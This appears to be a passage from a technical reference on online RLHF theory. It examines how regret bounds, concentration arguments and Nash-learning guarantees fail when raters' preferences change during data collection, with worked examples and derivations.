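Suppose the raters' rewards can change, and let r\*_t be the reward function in round t. The objective and the best policy then also depend on the round, so we write them as J_t and π\*_t. The natural target is dynamic regret, the sum over rounds of J_t(π\*_t) − J_t(π_t). Much of the theory carries over unchanged, but two steps fail: learning from old votes, and the last step, which turns a regret bound into a policy worth deploying.

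### Steps that still hold

XPO's regret decomposition is an algebraic identity about a single round, so it still holds when r\*_t replaces r\*. The identity behind the logarithmic rates also still holds: a policy optimal for a fitted reward falls short of π\*_t by β times its KL divergence from π\*_t. Wu and colleagues' bound on the ratio between a candidate policy and the reference model depends only on the range of the rewards, so it holds as long as they stay between 0 and 1.

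The coverability step also holds, because it compares how often past policies and the current policy produce a response, which doesn't depend on the raters' opinions. If a fitted reward matches the raters' current preferences on the responses in the dataset, it also matches them, on average over the run, on the responses that the current policy writes. But votes cast before the raters changed their minds can't be used to check whether the fitted reward matches their current preferences.

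### Old votes record old rewards

Let Δ_t be the true reward difference between two responses in round t, and h_π the difference that policy π implies through the DPO formula. The XPO proof needs the squared gap between them to be small on past comparisons. With a moving reward, there are two ways to write that requirement:

$$L^{\text{today}}_t(\pi)=\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i<t}\mathbb{E}_i\big[(h_\pi-\Delta_t)^2\big],\qquad L^{\text{recorded}}_t(\pi)=\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i<t}\mathbb{E}_i\big[(h_\pi-\Delta_i)^2\big].$$

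Here 𝔼_i averages over the comparison that the algorithm made in round i. The regret bound needs a small L^today, and the best policy π\*_t does have L^today equal to zero. But the learner can't estimate L^today, because raters cast the old votes according to Δ_i and not Δ_t. What it can estimate from votes is L^recorded, and there today's best policy scores

$$L^{\text{recorded}}_t(\pi^*_t)=\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i<t}\mathbb{E}_i\big[(\Delta_t-\Delta_i)^2\big],$$

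which is positive whenever the reward has moved on the pairs in the dataset. So either the zero-loss step holds and the concentration step fails, or the other way round. With a stationary oracle the two losses are the same function, and Xie and colleagues can use both steps at once.

If the algorithm compares the same kinds of responses throughout, the policy that minimises L^recorded has implied reward differences equal to the average of all past ones. Maximum likelihood treats votes in nearly the same way, since its fitted probability for a pair approaches the average of the probabilities under which raters voted. More votes reduce the learner's statistical uncertainty about this mix of past and present preferences, even if no rater currently holds it.

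The concentration lemma of Wu and colleagues fails when raters change their minds during collection. For N candidate preference functions, they prove that the squared errors of the maximum-likelihood fit P̂, summed over all past comparisons, are at most log(20N) with probability 95%. Their proof tracks the expected square root of the likelihood ratio between a wrong candidate and the truth from vote to vote. When the votes come from the true oracle, each vote multiplies this quantity by at most 1, so the likelihoods of wrong candidates shrink exponentially relative to that of the truth.

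Suppose today's raters prefer A to B with probability 0.3 and a wrong candidate puts it at 0.5. A vote from today's raters multiplies the quantity by 0.979. A vote from earlier raters, who preferred A with probability 0.7, multiplies it by 1.157 (calculated for this reference). Old votes therefore favor the wrong candidate, and each one raises the quantity by more than a new vote lowers it.

Optimistic algorithms can also underestimate rewards when preferences change. The proof for KL-UCB, the algorithm of Zhao and colleagues, requires the bonus to keep reward estimates above the true rewards, but the bonus shrinks as data accumulate. If raters come to like a response they used to dislike, the old data keep its estimate low, and the bonus is by then too small to make up the difference. A bandit algorithm without KL regularisation might almost stop trying the response. With regularisation,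 the ratio bound ensures that raters still vote on it, though possibly very rarely when β is small.

Pooling can also break realizability, even when every r\*_t belongs to the class. Suppose that almost all raters rank three responses A, B, C in the first third of the run, B, C, A in the second, and C, A, B in the last. At any given time, a reward function describes the raters well. But if each third supplies the same number of votes on each pair, the pooled votes show A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each about two thirds of the time. This is the same cycle as in the three-rater example, so no single reward function can describe the pooled preferences.

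### A rater who reverses at half time

For example, a rater might prefer response A to response B with probability 0.7 for 5,000 rounds and 0.3 for the next 5,000. Each round supplies one vote between A and B, and collecting that vote adds no regret. The learner pools all the votes and plays the response with more wins, using it for both of its choices in the dueling-bandit definition of regret. After t ≥ 5,000 votes, A's expected share of the wins is 0.3 + 2,000/t (all figures in this example were calculated for this reference).

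| Votes so far | Expected pooled share won by A | Rater's current preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 70.0% | 70%, about to change |
| 6,000 | 63.3% | 30% |
| 7,500 | 56.7% | 30% |
| 9,000 | 52.2% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 30% |
| 20,000, if the run continued | 40.0% | 30% |

The pooled share stays above one half until round 10,000, so the learner always chooses A. (In an actual run, chance shifts when the share reaches one half by a couple of hundred rounds in either direction.) The learner's static regret is 0 because A and B do equally well over the whole run. Its dynamic regret is 0.2 × 5,000 = 1,000.

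This learner uses every vote and weights them all equally, as the theorems prescribe, yet it makes the same choices as the learner that ignored the votes in the earlier reversal example.

The delay grows with the number of rounds before the reversal. If A's chance of winning drops from ½ + u to ½ − v at round t₀, the pooled share crosses one half only after another t₀·u/v rounds. A milder reversal therefore takes longer to detect. If the preference for A had fallen from 70% to 45% at round 5,000, the learner would have needed another 20,000 rounds to switch.

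The published bounds can't hold for such a run. At round 10,000, the fit is 0.2 away from the rater's current preference on every past comparison, so the squared errors sum to 10,000 × 0.04 = 400. With 1,000 candidate functions, the lemma of Wu and colleagues limits this sum to about 10. The constant bound in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* fails too. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two responses differ in reward by log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, and the fitted reward ranks the wrong one first for 5,000 rounds, so temperature-zero regret reaches about 4,240. If the run is twice as long and the reversal still comes halfway through, this regret doubles.

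### From small regret to a policy worth deploying

XPO ends by choosing the iterate with the highest J. If rewards change during the run, this choice depends on when the developer collects the validation votes. Votes spread over the whole run select the policy that best suits the average of past and present raters. Fresh votes at the end select for J_T, which is the right criterion, but the regret bound no longer guarantees that the chosen policy is good. The best iterate under J_T is still at least as good as the average iterate under J_T, but the proof only bounds each policy's regret under the J_t of its own round. In the half-time example, the learner chose A in every round, so no iterate is good under J_T.

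The alternative is to pick one of the T policies at random, as Zhao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues do to get their 1/ε sample complexities. That fails even when dynamic regret is small. If the reversal in the example comes at round 9,900 of 10,000, a learner that always plays A has a dynamic regret of only 0.2 × 100 = 20, or 0.002 per round. But every policy it could pick plays A, which falls short by 0.2 after the reversal, 100 times the average (calculated for this reference). A guarantee for the deployed policy would have to bound its shortfall under the preferences that raters have at the end of the run.

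### The cost of one small change

A complete reversal is an extreme case. A short calculation approximates the harm from a small change under pooling and KL regularisation. This approximation is the reference's own, not a published theorem.

Let the reward of one response change by δ after round t₀ and stay at its new value. (From here on, δ is the size of a reward change, not a failure probability.) After t rounds, a share t₀/t of the votes is old. The pooled fit is roughly the average of the old and new rewards, so its error, or bias, is

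$$b_t=\delta\,\frac{t_0}{t}.$$

The bias shrinks only as new votes outnumber old ones. The KL identity, expanded for small errors, gives a shortfall of 1/(2β) times the variance of the reward error under the best policy. If today's best policy gives the changed response probability p, that variance is p(1−p)b_t². The sum of t₀²/t² over the rounds from t₀ to T is close to t₀(1−t₀/T), so the total is

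$$\text{added regret}\approx\frac{p(1-p)}{2}\cdot\frac{\delta^2}{\beta}\;t_0\Big(1-\frac{t_0}{T}\Big).$$

Wu and colleagues prove that the shortfall never exceeds 1/β times the mean squared reward error. For the same bias, their inequality gives an upper limit of (δ²/β)·t₀(1−t₀/T) without the expansion. If raters change their minds halfway through collection, this limit is Tδ²/(4β). The shortfall given by the expansion is smaller by a constant factor, which is 8 when p is one half.

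The table gives the approximate regret for two responses that end up equally good, with T = 100,000, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. A change of size δ moves an evenly split vote by only 1.25 percentage points.

| Round of the change | Added regret by round 100,000 | Share of the change still missing from the final fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 28 | 10% |
| 50,000 | 78 | 50% |
| 90,000 | 28 | 90% |
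| 99,000 | 3 | 99% |

If raters change their minds early, the change adds little regret because new votes soon outweigh the old ones. A late change also adds little regret, but only because the run ends soon afterward. Nearly all of the resulting error remains in the final policy, which users receive.

For comparison, ordinary voting noise adds about log(T)/(2β), or 58, to this learner's regret over the whole run. A change halfway through the run therefore adds more regret than all the noise once δ exceeds 4√(log T/T), whatever the value of β. At 100,000 rounds, that threshold is 0.043, which moves an even vote from 50% to about 51%. At a million rounds, it is 0.015. Regret from noise grows like log T, while regret from a halfway change grows like T, so in a long enough run even a tiny lasting change pushes regret above a logarithmic bound. Noise adds more regret when the model has more parameters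 to estimate, and the threshold for δ rises roughly with the square root of their number.

The formula rests on several simplifications:

- **A fixed sampling distribution.** The algorithm compares the same kinds of responses at the same rates before and after the change. In real online RLHF the policy decides what raters see. If it has learned to avoid the changed response, new votes on that response come in slowly and the bias outlasts the formula.
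- **Averaged rewards.** Pooling averages vote probabilities, not rewards. The difference is negligible for small changes near an even vote, but not for large ones.
- **No restriction from the reward class.** The class must contain the mixture of old and new rewards. If it doesn't, the fit has a further error.
- **Separate noise.** Voting noise averages out to about zero, so to a first approximation its cost and the cost of the bias simply add up.
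- **One abrupt change.** If the reward instead drifts at a steady rate by the same total δ over the run, the bias after t rounds is δt/(2T), and the cost is a third of that of an abrupt change at half time.

### Results on wrong models and unreliable raters

A few recent theorems relax the assumption of perfect data, but they don't address raters who change their minds during collection.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) uses "reward shift" to mean a change in the distribution of prompts and responses as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. The true reward stays fixed. The paper shows that the resulting error in a policy's estimated value is at most C√L, where L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution and C ≥ 1 measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution.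 A change in raters' preferences would enter through L. Measured against the new reward, L would stay above zero however many votes the developer had from before the change, and C would multiply the error.

#### Misspecified rewards

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) drop realizability in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*. The true reward may lie outside the learner's class, but some function in the class is within ζ of it for every prompt and response. Their algorithm is KL-UCB with ζ added to the bonus. The bonus then never shrinks below ζ, which keeps the estimates optimistic. They prove that, with high probability,

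$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=O\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\big[d\,\log(NT)+T\zeta^2\big]\Big).$$

The second term, Tζ²/β, looks like the regret added by a change in the reward. If a reward moves once by δ, the function halfway between its old and new values is within δ/2 of both. Setting ζ = δ/2 makes the term Tδ²/(4β), which equals the upper limit for a change halfway through collection (calculated for this reference). This match suggests that a lasting change harms a pooled learner much as a wrong model would.

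Hong and colleagues assume one true reward for the whole run and measure regret against the best policy for it, so their theorem doesn't cover drift. Extending it would mean redoing the regression argument with an error that differs between rounds. Their algorithm also receives noisy numerical scores, and they leave preference feedback to future work. It requires ζ as an input, although they describe a wrapper that searches over possible values.

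Drift also differs from a wrong model class, which no selection of the data can fix. After raters change their minds, only the old votes are wrong, so a learner can avoid some of the added regret by using less old data. The Tζ² term therefore doesn't measure how much of the regret from drift is unavoidable.

#### Imperfect sources

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) come closer to the problem in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*. In each of T rounds, M sources, such as raters or reward models, vote between the same two outputs, one from the learner and one from a fixed reference policy. An ideal oracle defines the goal. Each source's vote probabilities can deviate from the oracle's, even in response to the learner's past behaviour, as long as that source's absolute deviations sum to at most ω over the run.

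Ignoring the size of the model and logarithmic factors, and assuming that the learner knows how its environment behaves, they prove the following:

- Their algorithm has regret of at most √(T/M) + ω.
- No algorithm can guarantee regret below the larger of √(T/M) and ω.
- An optimistic learner that pools all votes with equal weight, and allows only for random noise, can suffer regret of ω√T, up to a maximum of T.

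The last result is the most relevant to pooling. Suppose a badly briefed group of raters shifts one source's vote probabilities by 0.1 for 200 of 10,000 rounds, so that ω is 20. With a single source, the guarantee for the weighted algorithm is of order 100 + 20, while the worst case for the equal-weight learner is of order 20 × 100 = 2,000 (calculated for this reference, ignoring constants). The biased votes pull the equal-weight learner's fit away from the truth, and its confidence intervals are too narrow to include the truth because they allow only for noise. Because the learner chooses optimistically, it can then keep acting on the error for many rounds.

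Shi and colleagues prevent this by giving less weight to votes on comparisons where the fit was still uncertain, since those votes can change the fit the most. The weights don't depend on a vote's age, so recent raters' votes don't systematically get more weight.

The framework gives almost no useful guarantee when a change lasts. In the 0.7/0.3 example, the deviations from any fixed ideal probability between 0.3 and 0.7 sum to 0.4 × 5,000 = 2,000 (calculated for this reference). This is a fifth of T and stays a fifth in longer runs with the same pattern, so the upper bound grows linearly. Yet by the measures of change introduced earlier, S is 1 and V_T is 0.4, however long the run. The budget ω depends on how long a deviation lasts, whereas V_T measures only how far the probability moves. Shi and colleagues write that their budget is meant to allow varied deviations "while ruling out unbounded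 adversarial drift".

Their lower bound also doesn't show that drift makes learning impossible. It relies on a case in which the ideal oracle slightly favours one of two actions while every source votes at random throughout, so the votes contain no information about the goal. But raters who have changed their minds still vote according to their present preferences, which are the goal. The counterexample to equal weighting concerns an optimistic least-squares learner without KL regularisation, so it doesn't prove that XPO or greedy sampling would do as badly.

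Averaging M votes on each comparison reduces the noise but doesn't reduce a deviation that the raters share. If all the raters change their minds in the same way, adding more raters per comparison doesn't reduce the bias from old votes.

### Fresh batches without pooling

In iterative DPO, a developer could avoid old votes by fitting each new policy to the latest batch alone. Any error from earlier rounds would then disappear from the loss, which would mix old and new preferences only if raters changed their minds during the latest batch.

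Fitting only the latest batch increases noise. Suppose there are three batches of 20,000 comparisons, as in the experiment by Dong and colleagues, and a reward changes by δ between the second and third. The pooled fit is then off by 2δ/3, while a fit to the last batch alone has no bias but three times the noise variance. In the two-response model, dropping the old batches gives a more accurate fit once δ exceeds about 0.017, which shifts a 50% preference by less than half a percentage point. With 1,000 parameters to estimate instead of one, the threshold rises to about 0.55, a shift from 50% to 63% (calculated for this reference). A language model has far more than 1,000 parameters, but the effective number is uncertain because prompts share much of what the model needs to learn. For a moderate change in preferences, pooling could well be the better choice.

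Dropping old batches also loses coverage, because the latest batch contains responses that the current policy tends to generate and few that only earlier policies generated. The coverability argument relies on comparisons accumulating, and without the old ones the count of possible surprises restarts with every batch.

Old preferences can also return through the reference model. Some versions of iterative training use the previous round's policy as the new reference. If π₀ is the original reference and r̂₁, r̂₂ and r̂₃ are the rewards fitted to three separate batches, applying the closed-form solution three times gives

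$$\pi_3(a|x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat r_1(x,a)+\hat r_2(x,a)+\hat r_3(x,a)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The three batches count equally in the final policy, although they were never pooled in a single loss (derived for this reference). If raters favour A by 1 in the first two batches and B by 1 in the third, the final policy still favours A. The greedy procedure in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* avoids this by regularising every update towards the original reference model. A developer who trains on fresh batches to follow recent preferences would have to do the same, and accept that each new policy must relearn from one batch everything that raters still agree on.

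## What do the guarantees for Nash learning say, and do they survive a moving rater?

When raters change their minds, pooled votes can form a cycle that no reward function fits. A function that gives every pair of responses its own probability can fit any cycle, so a learner that uses one instead of a reward avoids this failure. Most of the other problems remain, and there is a new one, because averaging the policies, the classical way to get an equilibrium from self-play, stops working.

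### The case against a single reward

Nash learning starts with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that a rater prefers the first. It then looks for the Nash policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time (leaving KL penalties aside).

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a Nash policy suits a divided population better than a reward does. In their example, one group of raters always prefers B to A, a second always prefers A to C, and a third always prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the second and third groups are equally large, the policy that maximises the fitted reward answers only A when the first group is slightly less than a third of raters, and only B when it is slightly more. The Nash policy mixes all three responses and gives C a probability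 equal to the first group's share. When that share rises from 32% to 35%, the reward-based policy switches entirely from A to B, while the Nash policy moves three percentage points of probability to C (calculated for this reference from the paper's formulas).

Some evidence also suggests that preference models predict votes better than reward models do. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compares a reward model and a preference model trained from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same data. On a standard test set, the preference model was right on 94.8% of reasoning comparisons and the reward model on 87.8%. In the other three categories, the two were within two percentage points.

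Munos and colleagues add that a fitted reward depends on which responses the raters compared, whereas a preference model with enough data does not. They conclude that a developer can keep a preference model across training rounds and add new votes to it. This is a drawback if the rater's preferences change, because the model is still fitted to the old votes.

### The preference game and its duality gap

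Write P(π ≻ π′) for the chance that a response from policy π beats one from π′. With KL penalties for both players, the game is

$$J(\pi,\pi')=P(\pi\succ\pi')-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts. One player chooses π to raise J and the other chooses π′ to lower it. The *duality gap* measures how far a policy is from the Nash policy:

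$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\pi)-\min_{\pi'}J(\pi,\pi').$$

The duality gap is never negative, and it is zero only for the Nash policy. Since J(π,π′) = 1 − J(π′,π), the gap is twice the amount by which π falls short of a tie against its strongest opponent. In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Without the KL terms, a policy that always answers A wins a third of the time against C, so it falls 1/6 short of a tie and its duality gap is 1/3. Several papers define regret as the sum of this shortfall, which is half the gap, over all rounds.

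### Self-play when the preferences are known

The simplest way to search for the Nash policy is to jump to the best response to the current policy. In the cycle this goes from A to C to B and back to A for ever. Self-play algorithms therefore take smaller steps. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, use the following update, here for a single prompt:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)^{\gamma\beta}\,\pi_t(a)^{1-\gamma\beta}\,\exp\big(\gamma\,P(a\succ\pi_t)\big).$$

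The step size is γ. The papers use η, which also has other meanings, for either the step size or its inverse. The last factor gives more weight to responses that beat the current policy, and the first pulls the policy towards the reference model. The table, calculated for this report, shows one update in the cycle with a uniform reference model, β = 0.1 and γ = 1.

| Response | Current probability | Win rate against current policy | New probability | Win rate against new policy |
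|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50.0% | 51.7% | 49.1% | 51.2% |
| B | 30.0% | 45.0% | 29.0% | 45.5% |
| C | 20.0% | 53.3% | 21.9% | 53.3% |

C gains probability because it beats A, currently the most probable response. A wins slightly more than half the time but still loses probability, because the pull towards the uniform reference outweighs its advantage. Near the equilibrium, where each response has probability one third, every update shrinks the remaining distance by about a tenth. Without the KL term, the policy would spiral slowly outwards. Older theory therefore relied on the average of the policies, which converges even when the policies circle.

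Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, differs in one respect: the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the reference model. They prove that each iteration multiplies the KL divergence from the Nash policy π\* by at most 1 − γβ and adds at most 2γ². With a step size of 2/(β(t+2)) at iteration t, this gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_T)\le\frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)}.$$

The guarantee is for the last policy, so a developer needn't store the earlier ones. INPO, an algorithm by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, has a last-iterate guarantee of the same order. They also prove that, with a different step size, the average of its policies has a duality gap of order 1/√T. At β = 0.1, the Nash-MD bound takes about 8,000 iterations to fall to 0.1 (calculated for this reference), while the INPO experiments ran for three iterations.

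These theorems state their guarantees in terms of iterations rather than votes because they assume exact win rates. In practice, INPO draws both responses in each pair from the current policy π_t, collects a vote on each pair, and fits the next policy to that batch alone. One vote per pair is enough because the opposing response is a random draw from π_t, so the votes average out to the win rate. Zhang, Yu and colleagues leave the number of votes needed to future work.

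### Learning the preferences from votes

Ye and colleagues do count votes. They assume realizability for a finite class of N candidate preference functions. In each of T rounds, their algorithm fits a preference function to all past votes by maximum likelihood and computes its Nash policy. That policy writes one response. An enhancer writes the other, as in the algorithm of Xiong and colleagues. If d is the eluder coefficient of the class, a relative of the eluder dimension, about 2d rounds suffice, with

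$$m=\frac{18\,T\log(2TN/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

votes in each. With probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of the policies then falls at most ε short of a tie against any opponent. For ten rounds, 1,000 candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 2.3 million votes (calculated for this reference). The proof shows that the data must cover at least one round's policy well, but not which round, so the developer has to find the good policy with validation votes.

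Wu and colleagues improved the implied √T regret to log T with greedy sampling, but their bound has the same e^(1/β) factor as in their Bradley–Terry result. A game is harder to analyse because the strongest opponent changes with the learner's policy. In their proof, they let the opponent respond to the learner, then compare the learner with the best reply to that opponent. With the opponent held fixed, the problem is again to maximise a single KL-regularised objective, so the squared-error argument applies.

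Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, show that the squared error doesn't depend on the KL divergence in particular. In their model, each response has a vector φ of d features, and

$$P(a\succ b)=\mu\big(\phi_a^{\top}\Theta\,\phi_b\big),\qquad \Theta^{\top}=-\Theta,$$

where μ is a known increasing function, such as the logistic, and Θ is an unknown matrix. This model can represent cycles. If three responses have two-dimensional features spaced evenly around a circle and Θ has off-diagonal entries 0.8 and −0.8, each response beats the next about two thirds of the time (calculated for this reference).

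The argument starts from the fact that any policy ties with itself under every candidate Θ. An estimation error therefore matters only to the extent that the policy differs from its strongest opponent, and the gap is at most the error times the distance between the two. Any strongly convex penalty limits that distance to a multiple of the gap's square root, so the gap is at most a multiple of the squared error. Greedy sampling then has regret of order d⁴(log T)²/β, provided that the available responses cover all feature directions.

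#### Exploration

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that INPO can fail in the same way as online DPO, by never sampling the responses that would expose its weaknesses. In their example, the duality gap stays above a constant until the number of samples reaches the order of e^(1/(4β)). At β = 0.01, a run with 1.8 billion samples would still fail with probability at least 90% (calculated for this reference). They also note that the logarithmic bounds of Wu and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues still depend exponentially on 1/β under KL regularisation.

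To remedy this, ENPO adds an explorer policy that looks for opponents on which the data still allow large disagreement. Its regret is of order √T, with no exponential factor. A second algorithm, BENPO, has regret of order d·log(NT)/β, but it must fit a preference function and solve a game in every round.

In round t, ENPO compares every response collected so far with t fresh responses from the current policy, which adds up to about 26 million votes in 100 rounds (calculated for this reference). Because every old response gets new votes, the loss reflects current preferences even if raters change their minds. The theorem still assumes a fixed oracle, though. The experiments also used a fixed oracle, a frozen reward model, and tested a simplified version of ENPO. Because a reward model gives each response one score, the experiments didn't test cyclic preferences either.

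### Two kinds of change

Nan and colleagues describe the learner's objective in this game as nonstationary. They mean that the value of a response depends on the opponent, which in self-play is the learner itself. In round t, INPO's loss is

$$\ell_t(\pi)=-P(\pi\succ\pi_t)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Only π_t in it changes over time. In the worked update, B's win rate rose from 45.0% to 45.5% although no rater changed their mind. Self-play algorithms are built to handle a changing policy, but that is not evidence that they can handle changing preferences, where P becomes P_t.

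### The last iterate aims at a moving target

If P changes, the Nash policy changes too, and the iterates in a last-iterate theorem no longer have a single π\* to converge to. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023) warn in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games* that equilibria can jump after a tiny change in payoffs. With two responses, A and B, and no KL term, a drop in A's win rate from 50.1% to 49.9% moves the Nash policy from always choosing A to always choosing B.

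KL regularisation prevents such jumps. If no vote probability changes by more than Δ, then the old and new Nash policies satisfy

$$\sum_a\big|\pi^*_{\mathrm{new}}(a)-\pi^*_{\mathrm{old}}(a)\big|\le\frac{\Delta}{\beta}.$$

This follows from subtracting the optimality conditions for the two policies and taking the inner product with the difference between the policies. The win-rate terms that don't involve the change in P cancel by symmetry, and Pinsker's inequality then gives the bound (derived for this reference). Over a whole run, the Nash policy therefore moves by at most V_T/β. At β = 0.1, a change of two percentage points in the votes can shift at most 10% of the policy's probability.

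Nash-MD and INPO follow such movements slowly, even if every update uses the raters' current win rates. With the decreasing step sizes in their last-iterate theorems, repeated updates give (derived for this reference)

$$\log\frac{\pi_T(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}\approx\frac1\beta\sum_{s<T}\frac{2s}{T^2}\,P_s(a\succ\pi_s)+\text{constant},$$

with the mixed opponent in place of π_s for Nash-MD. Later rounds count for more, but the first half of the run still supplies a quarter of the total weight.

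Suppose the rater prefers A with probability 0.7 for 5,000 rounds and 0.3 for the next 5,000, with a uniform reference model and β = 0.1. The policy starts to favour B at about round 7,070, compared with round 10,000 for a learner that pools all votes. At the end, the policy answers A 27% of the time, compared with 12% for the Nash policy for the rater's current preferences and 50% for the Nash policy for the pooled votes (calculated for this reference).

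INPO thus avoids pooling in its loss, but old preferences still affect the policy from which each update starts. A constant step size would make their weight decay exponentially, but the policy would then no longer converge fully even when raters' preferences don't change. In that case, the recursion for Nash-MD only bounds the KL divergence at about 2γ/β.

### Averaging fails when preferences vary

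The classical route from regret to equilibrium uses one line of algebra. Let π̄ be the average of the policies π₁, …, π_T. With a fixed P, the average win rate of any response i against the learner is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}P(i\succ\pi_t)=P(i\succ\bar\pi),$$

because win rates are linear in the opponent's policy. If the learner has low regret against every i, the left side is barely above one half for each of them. No response then beats π̄ by much, so π̄ is close to an equilibrium. INPO's guarantee for the average policy rests on this step, with the KL terms added.

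With a moving oracle, the left side becomes the average of P_t(i ≻ π_t). The average preferences P̄ and the average policy give something else:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}P_t(i\succ\pi_t)-\bar P(i\succ\bar\pi)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a\big[P_t(i\succ a)-\bar P(i\succ a)\big]\big[\pi_t(a)-\bar\pi(a)\big].$$

The right side is a covariance between preferences and policies over time. It is zero if either stays fixed, but the two move together when a learner updates its policy to follow its raters' changing preferences.

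A two-response example shows the effect (calculated for this reference, without KL terms). Raters prefer A to B with probability 0.9 in the first half of a run and 0.4 in the second. The learner always gives the preferred response, A in the first half and B in the second. Its static regret is negative against both responses, and its average policy is half A and half B. But under the average preferences, A beats B 65% of the time, so the equilibrium policy is to always answer A, which beats the average policy 57.5% of the time. The average policy is also not an equilibrium for the current, second-half raters, who prefer B to it 55% of the time.

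Anagnostides and colleagues write that the classical results on averages "are of little use beyond static games", so the developer has to choose a target. An equilibrium of the average preferences treats raters from different dates as one population. That may be what a developer wants if the changes are temporary, but it is the wrong policy if the latest raters are right.

### What low regret still offers

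The guarantee of low regret against a fixed comparator still holds when the rater changes. The standard analysis of mirror descent, the family to which INPO's update belongs, allows any sequence of bounded losses, whether they change because of the opponent or the rater. Given the true win rates in each round, such a learner can still ensure that no single response, used throughout, would have outperformed it by more than order 1/√T on average. The next sections cover the case where the learner receives only votes.

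A learner that plays the Nash policy of a pooled preference model has no such protection. Suppose raters' preferences follow the A-B-C cycle for 5,000 rounds, with each win at probability 2/3. For the next 5,000 rounds, they prefer A to both B and C with probability 2/3 and are indifferent between B and C. Each pair gets the same number of votes throughout, and there are no KL terms. C still narrowly beats A in the pooled votes until the last round, so the pooled game remains a cycle. Its Nash policy never gives A a probability above one third, and it moves probability from B to C although raters now prefer A to C. A beats this policy 61% of the time throughout the second phase, so static regret against A reaches about 556, and it doubles if both phases double in length (calculated for this reference).

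Rivera Cardoso, Abernethy and colleagues (2019), in *Competing Against Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games with Evolving Payoffs*, prove a general conflict of this kind. No algorithm can guarantee both low regret for each player and a total payoff close to the equilibrium value of the averaged game. Their algorithm achieves the second goal by solving the pooled game in every round. The theorem doesn't apply directly to self-play on preferences, because a policy playing against itself wins exactly half the time, which is also the value of every preference game. For the same reason, any measure based only on the game's value gives every self-play policy a perfect score, so claims about tracking raters need the duality gap or a similar measure.

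Low static regret doesn't ensure tracking, as the half-time example shows. *Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for games. A learner that solves the pooled game has regret of only order log T, but it finishes midway between the old equilibrium and the new one.

### Games whose payoffs change

A small literature bounds the duality gap when payoffs change. In *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) combine many learners with different step sizes, so the players needn't know in advance how much the game will change. Each player's static regret is at most of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, however the game changes. The total duality gap grows more slowly than T if the sum of the squared payoff changes does too, along with either the total movement of the equilibria or the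 total deviation from the average game. For a single lasting reversal, the total gap is of order √T, while that of a pooled learner can grow like T (calculated for this reference from their theorem).

Anagnostides and colleagues obtain a related result with a simple method, optimistic gradient descent, which uses the last round's payoffs as a forecast of the next. If the game's total variation grows more slowly than T, almost all of the method's policies are approximate equilibria of the game in their own round. They also measure how far approximate equilibria move instead of exact ones, which can make the measured change far smaller when exact equilibria jump but very little payoff is at stake.

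"Almost all" rounds may exclude the last one, which matters most to a developer about to deploy a policy. Liu and colleagues address this with a regret that discounts the past:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho^{\,T-t}\,\mathrm{gap}_t,\qquad 0<\rho<1,$$

where gap_t compares the players' choices with that round's equilibrium. The final round has weight one, so if the sum tends to zero, the final gap does too. For gradient descent with a constant step size, they prove that this happens when the equilibrium's movement per round tends to zero. By the bound above, it is enough that vote probabilities change less and less from round to round. The effect of one abrupt change fades geometrically, but a change just before the end still leaves a large error.

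Their theorem requires payoffs that are strongly convex for one player and strongly concave for the other, which the KL terms ensure. It also requires that the payoffs' slopes not change too sharply, but the rate at which the KL term's slope changes grows without limit as a response's probability approaches zero. Long responses from a language model have extremely small probabilities, so the constants would be enormous. The algorithm of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues has a different scaling problem because it includes a separate learner for every possible response.

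The tracking results also assume more informative feedback than votes. In the first two papers, each player sees how every action would have done against the opponent's current policy. Liu and colleagues use gradients or, in one version, exact values of the current payoff function at several chosen points. In RLHF, each such value is a win rate. Estimating one to within about one percentage point takes about 2,500 votes (calculated for this reference), all cast before the raters' preferences change again.

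## Do raters' preferences move while data are being collected?

People who compare the same two options again a few days later often choose differently. A stationary preference oracle also returns different votes on the same pair, so these reversals alone don't show that the oracle has changed. It has changed only if the probabilities behind the votes have changed, and most studies of repeated ratings can't show whether they did.

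### Why votes on the same pair differ

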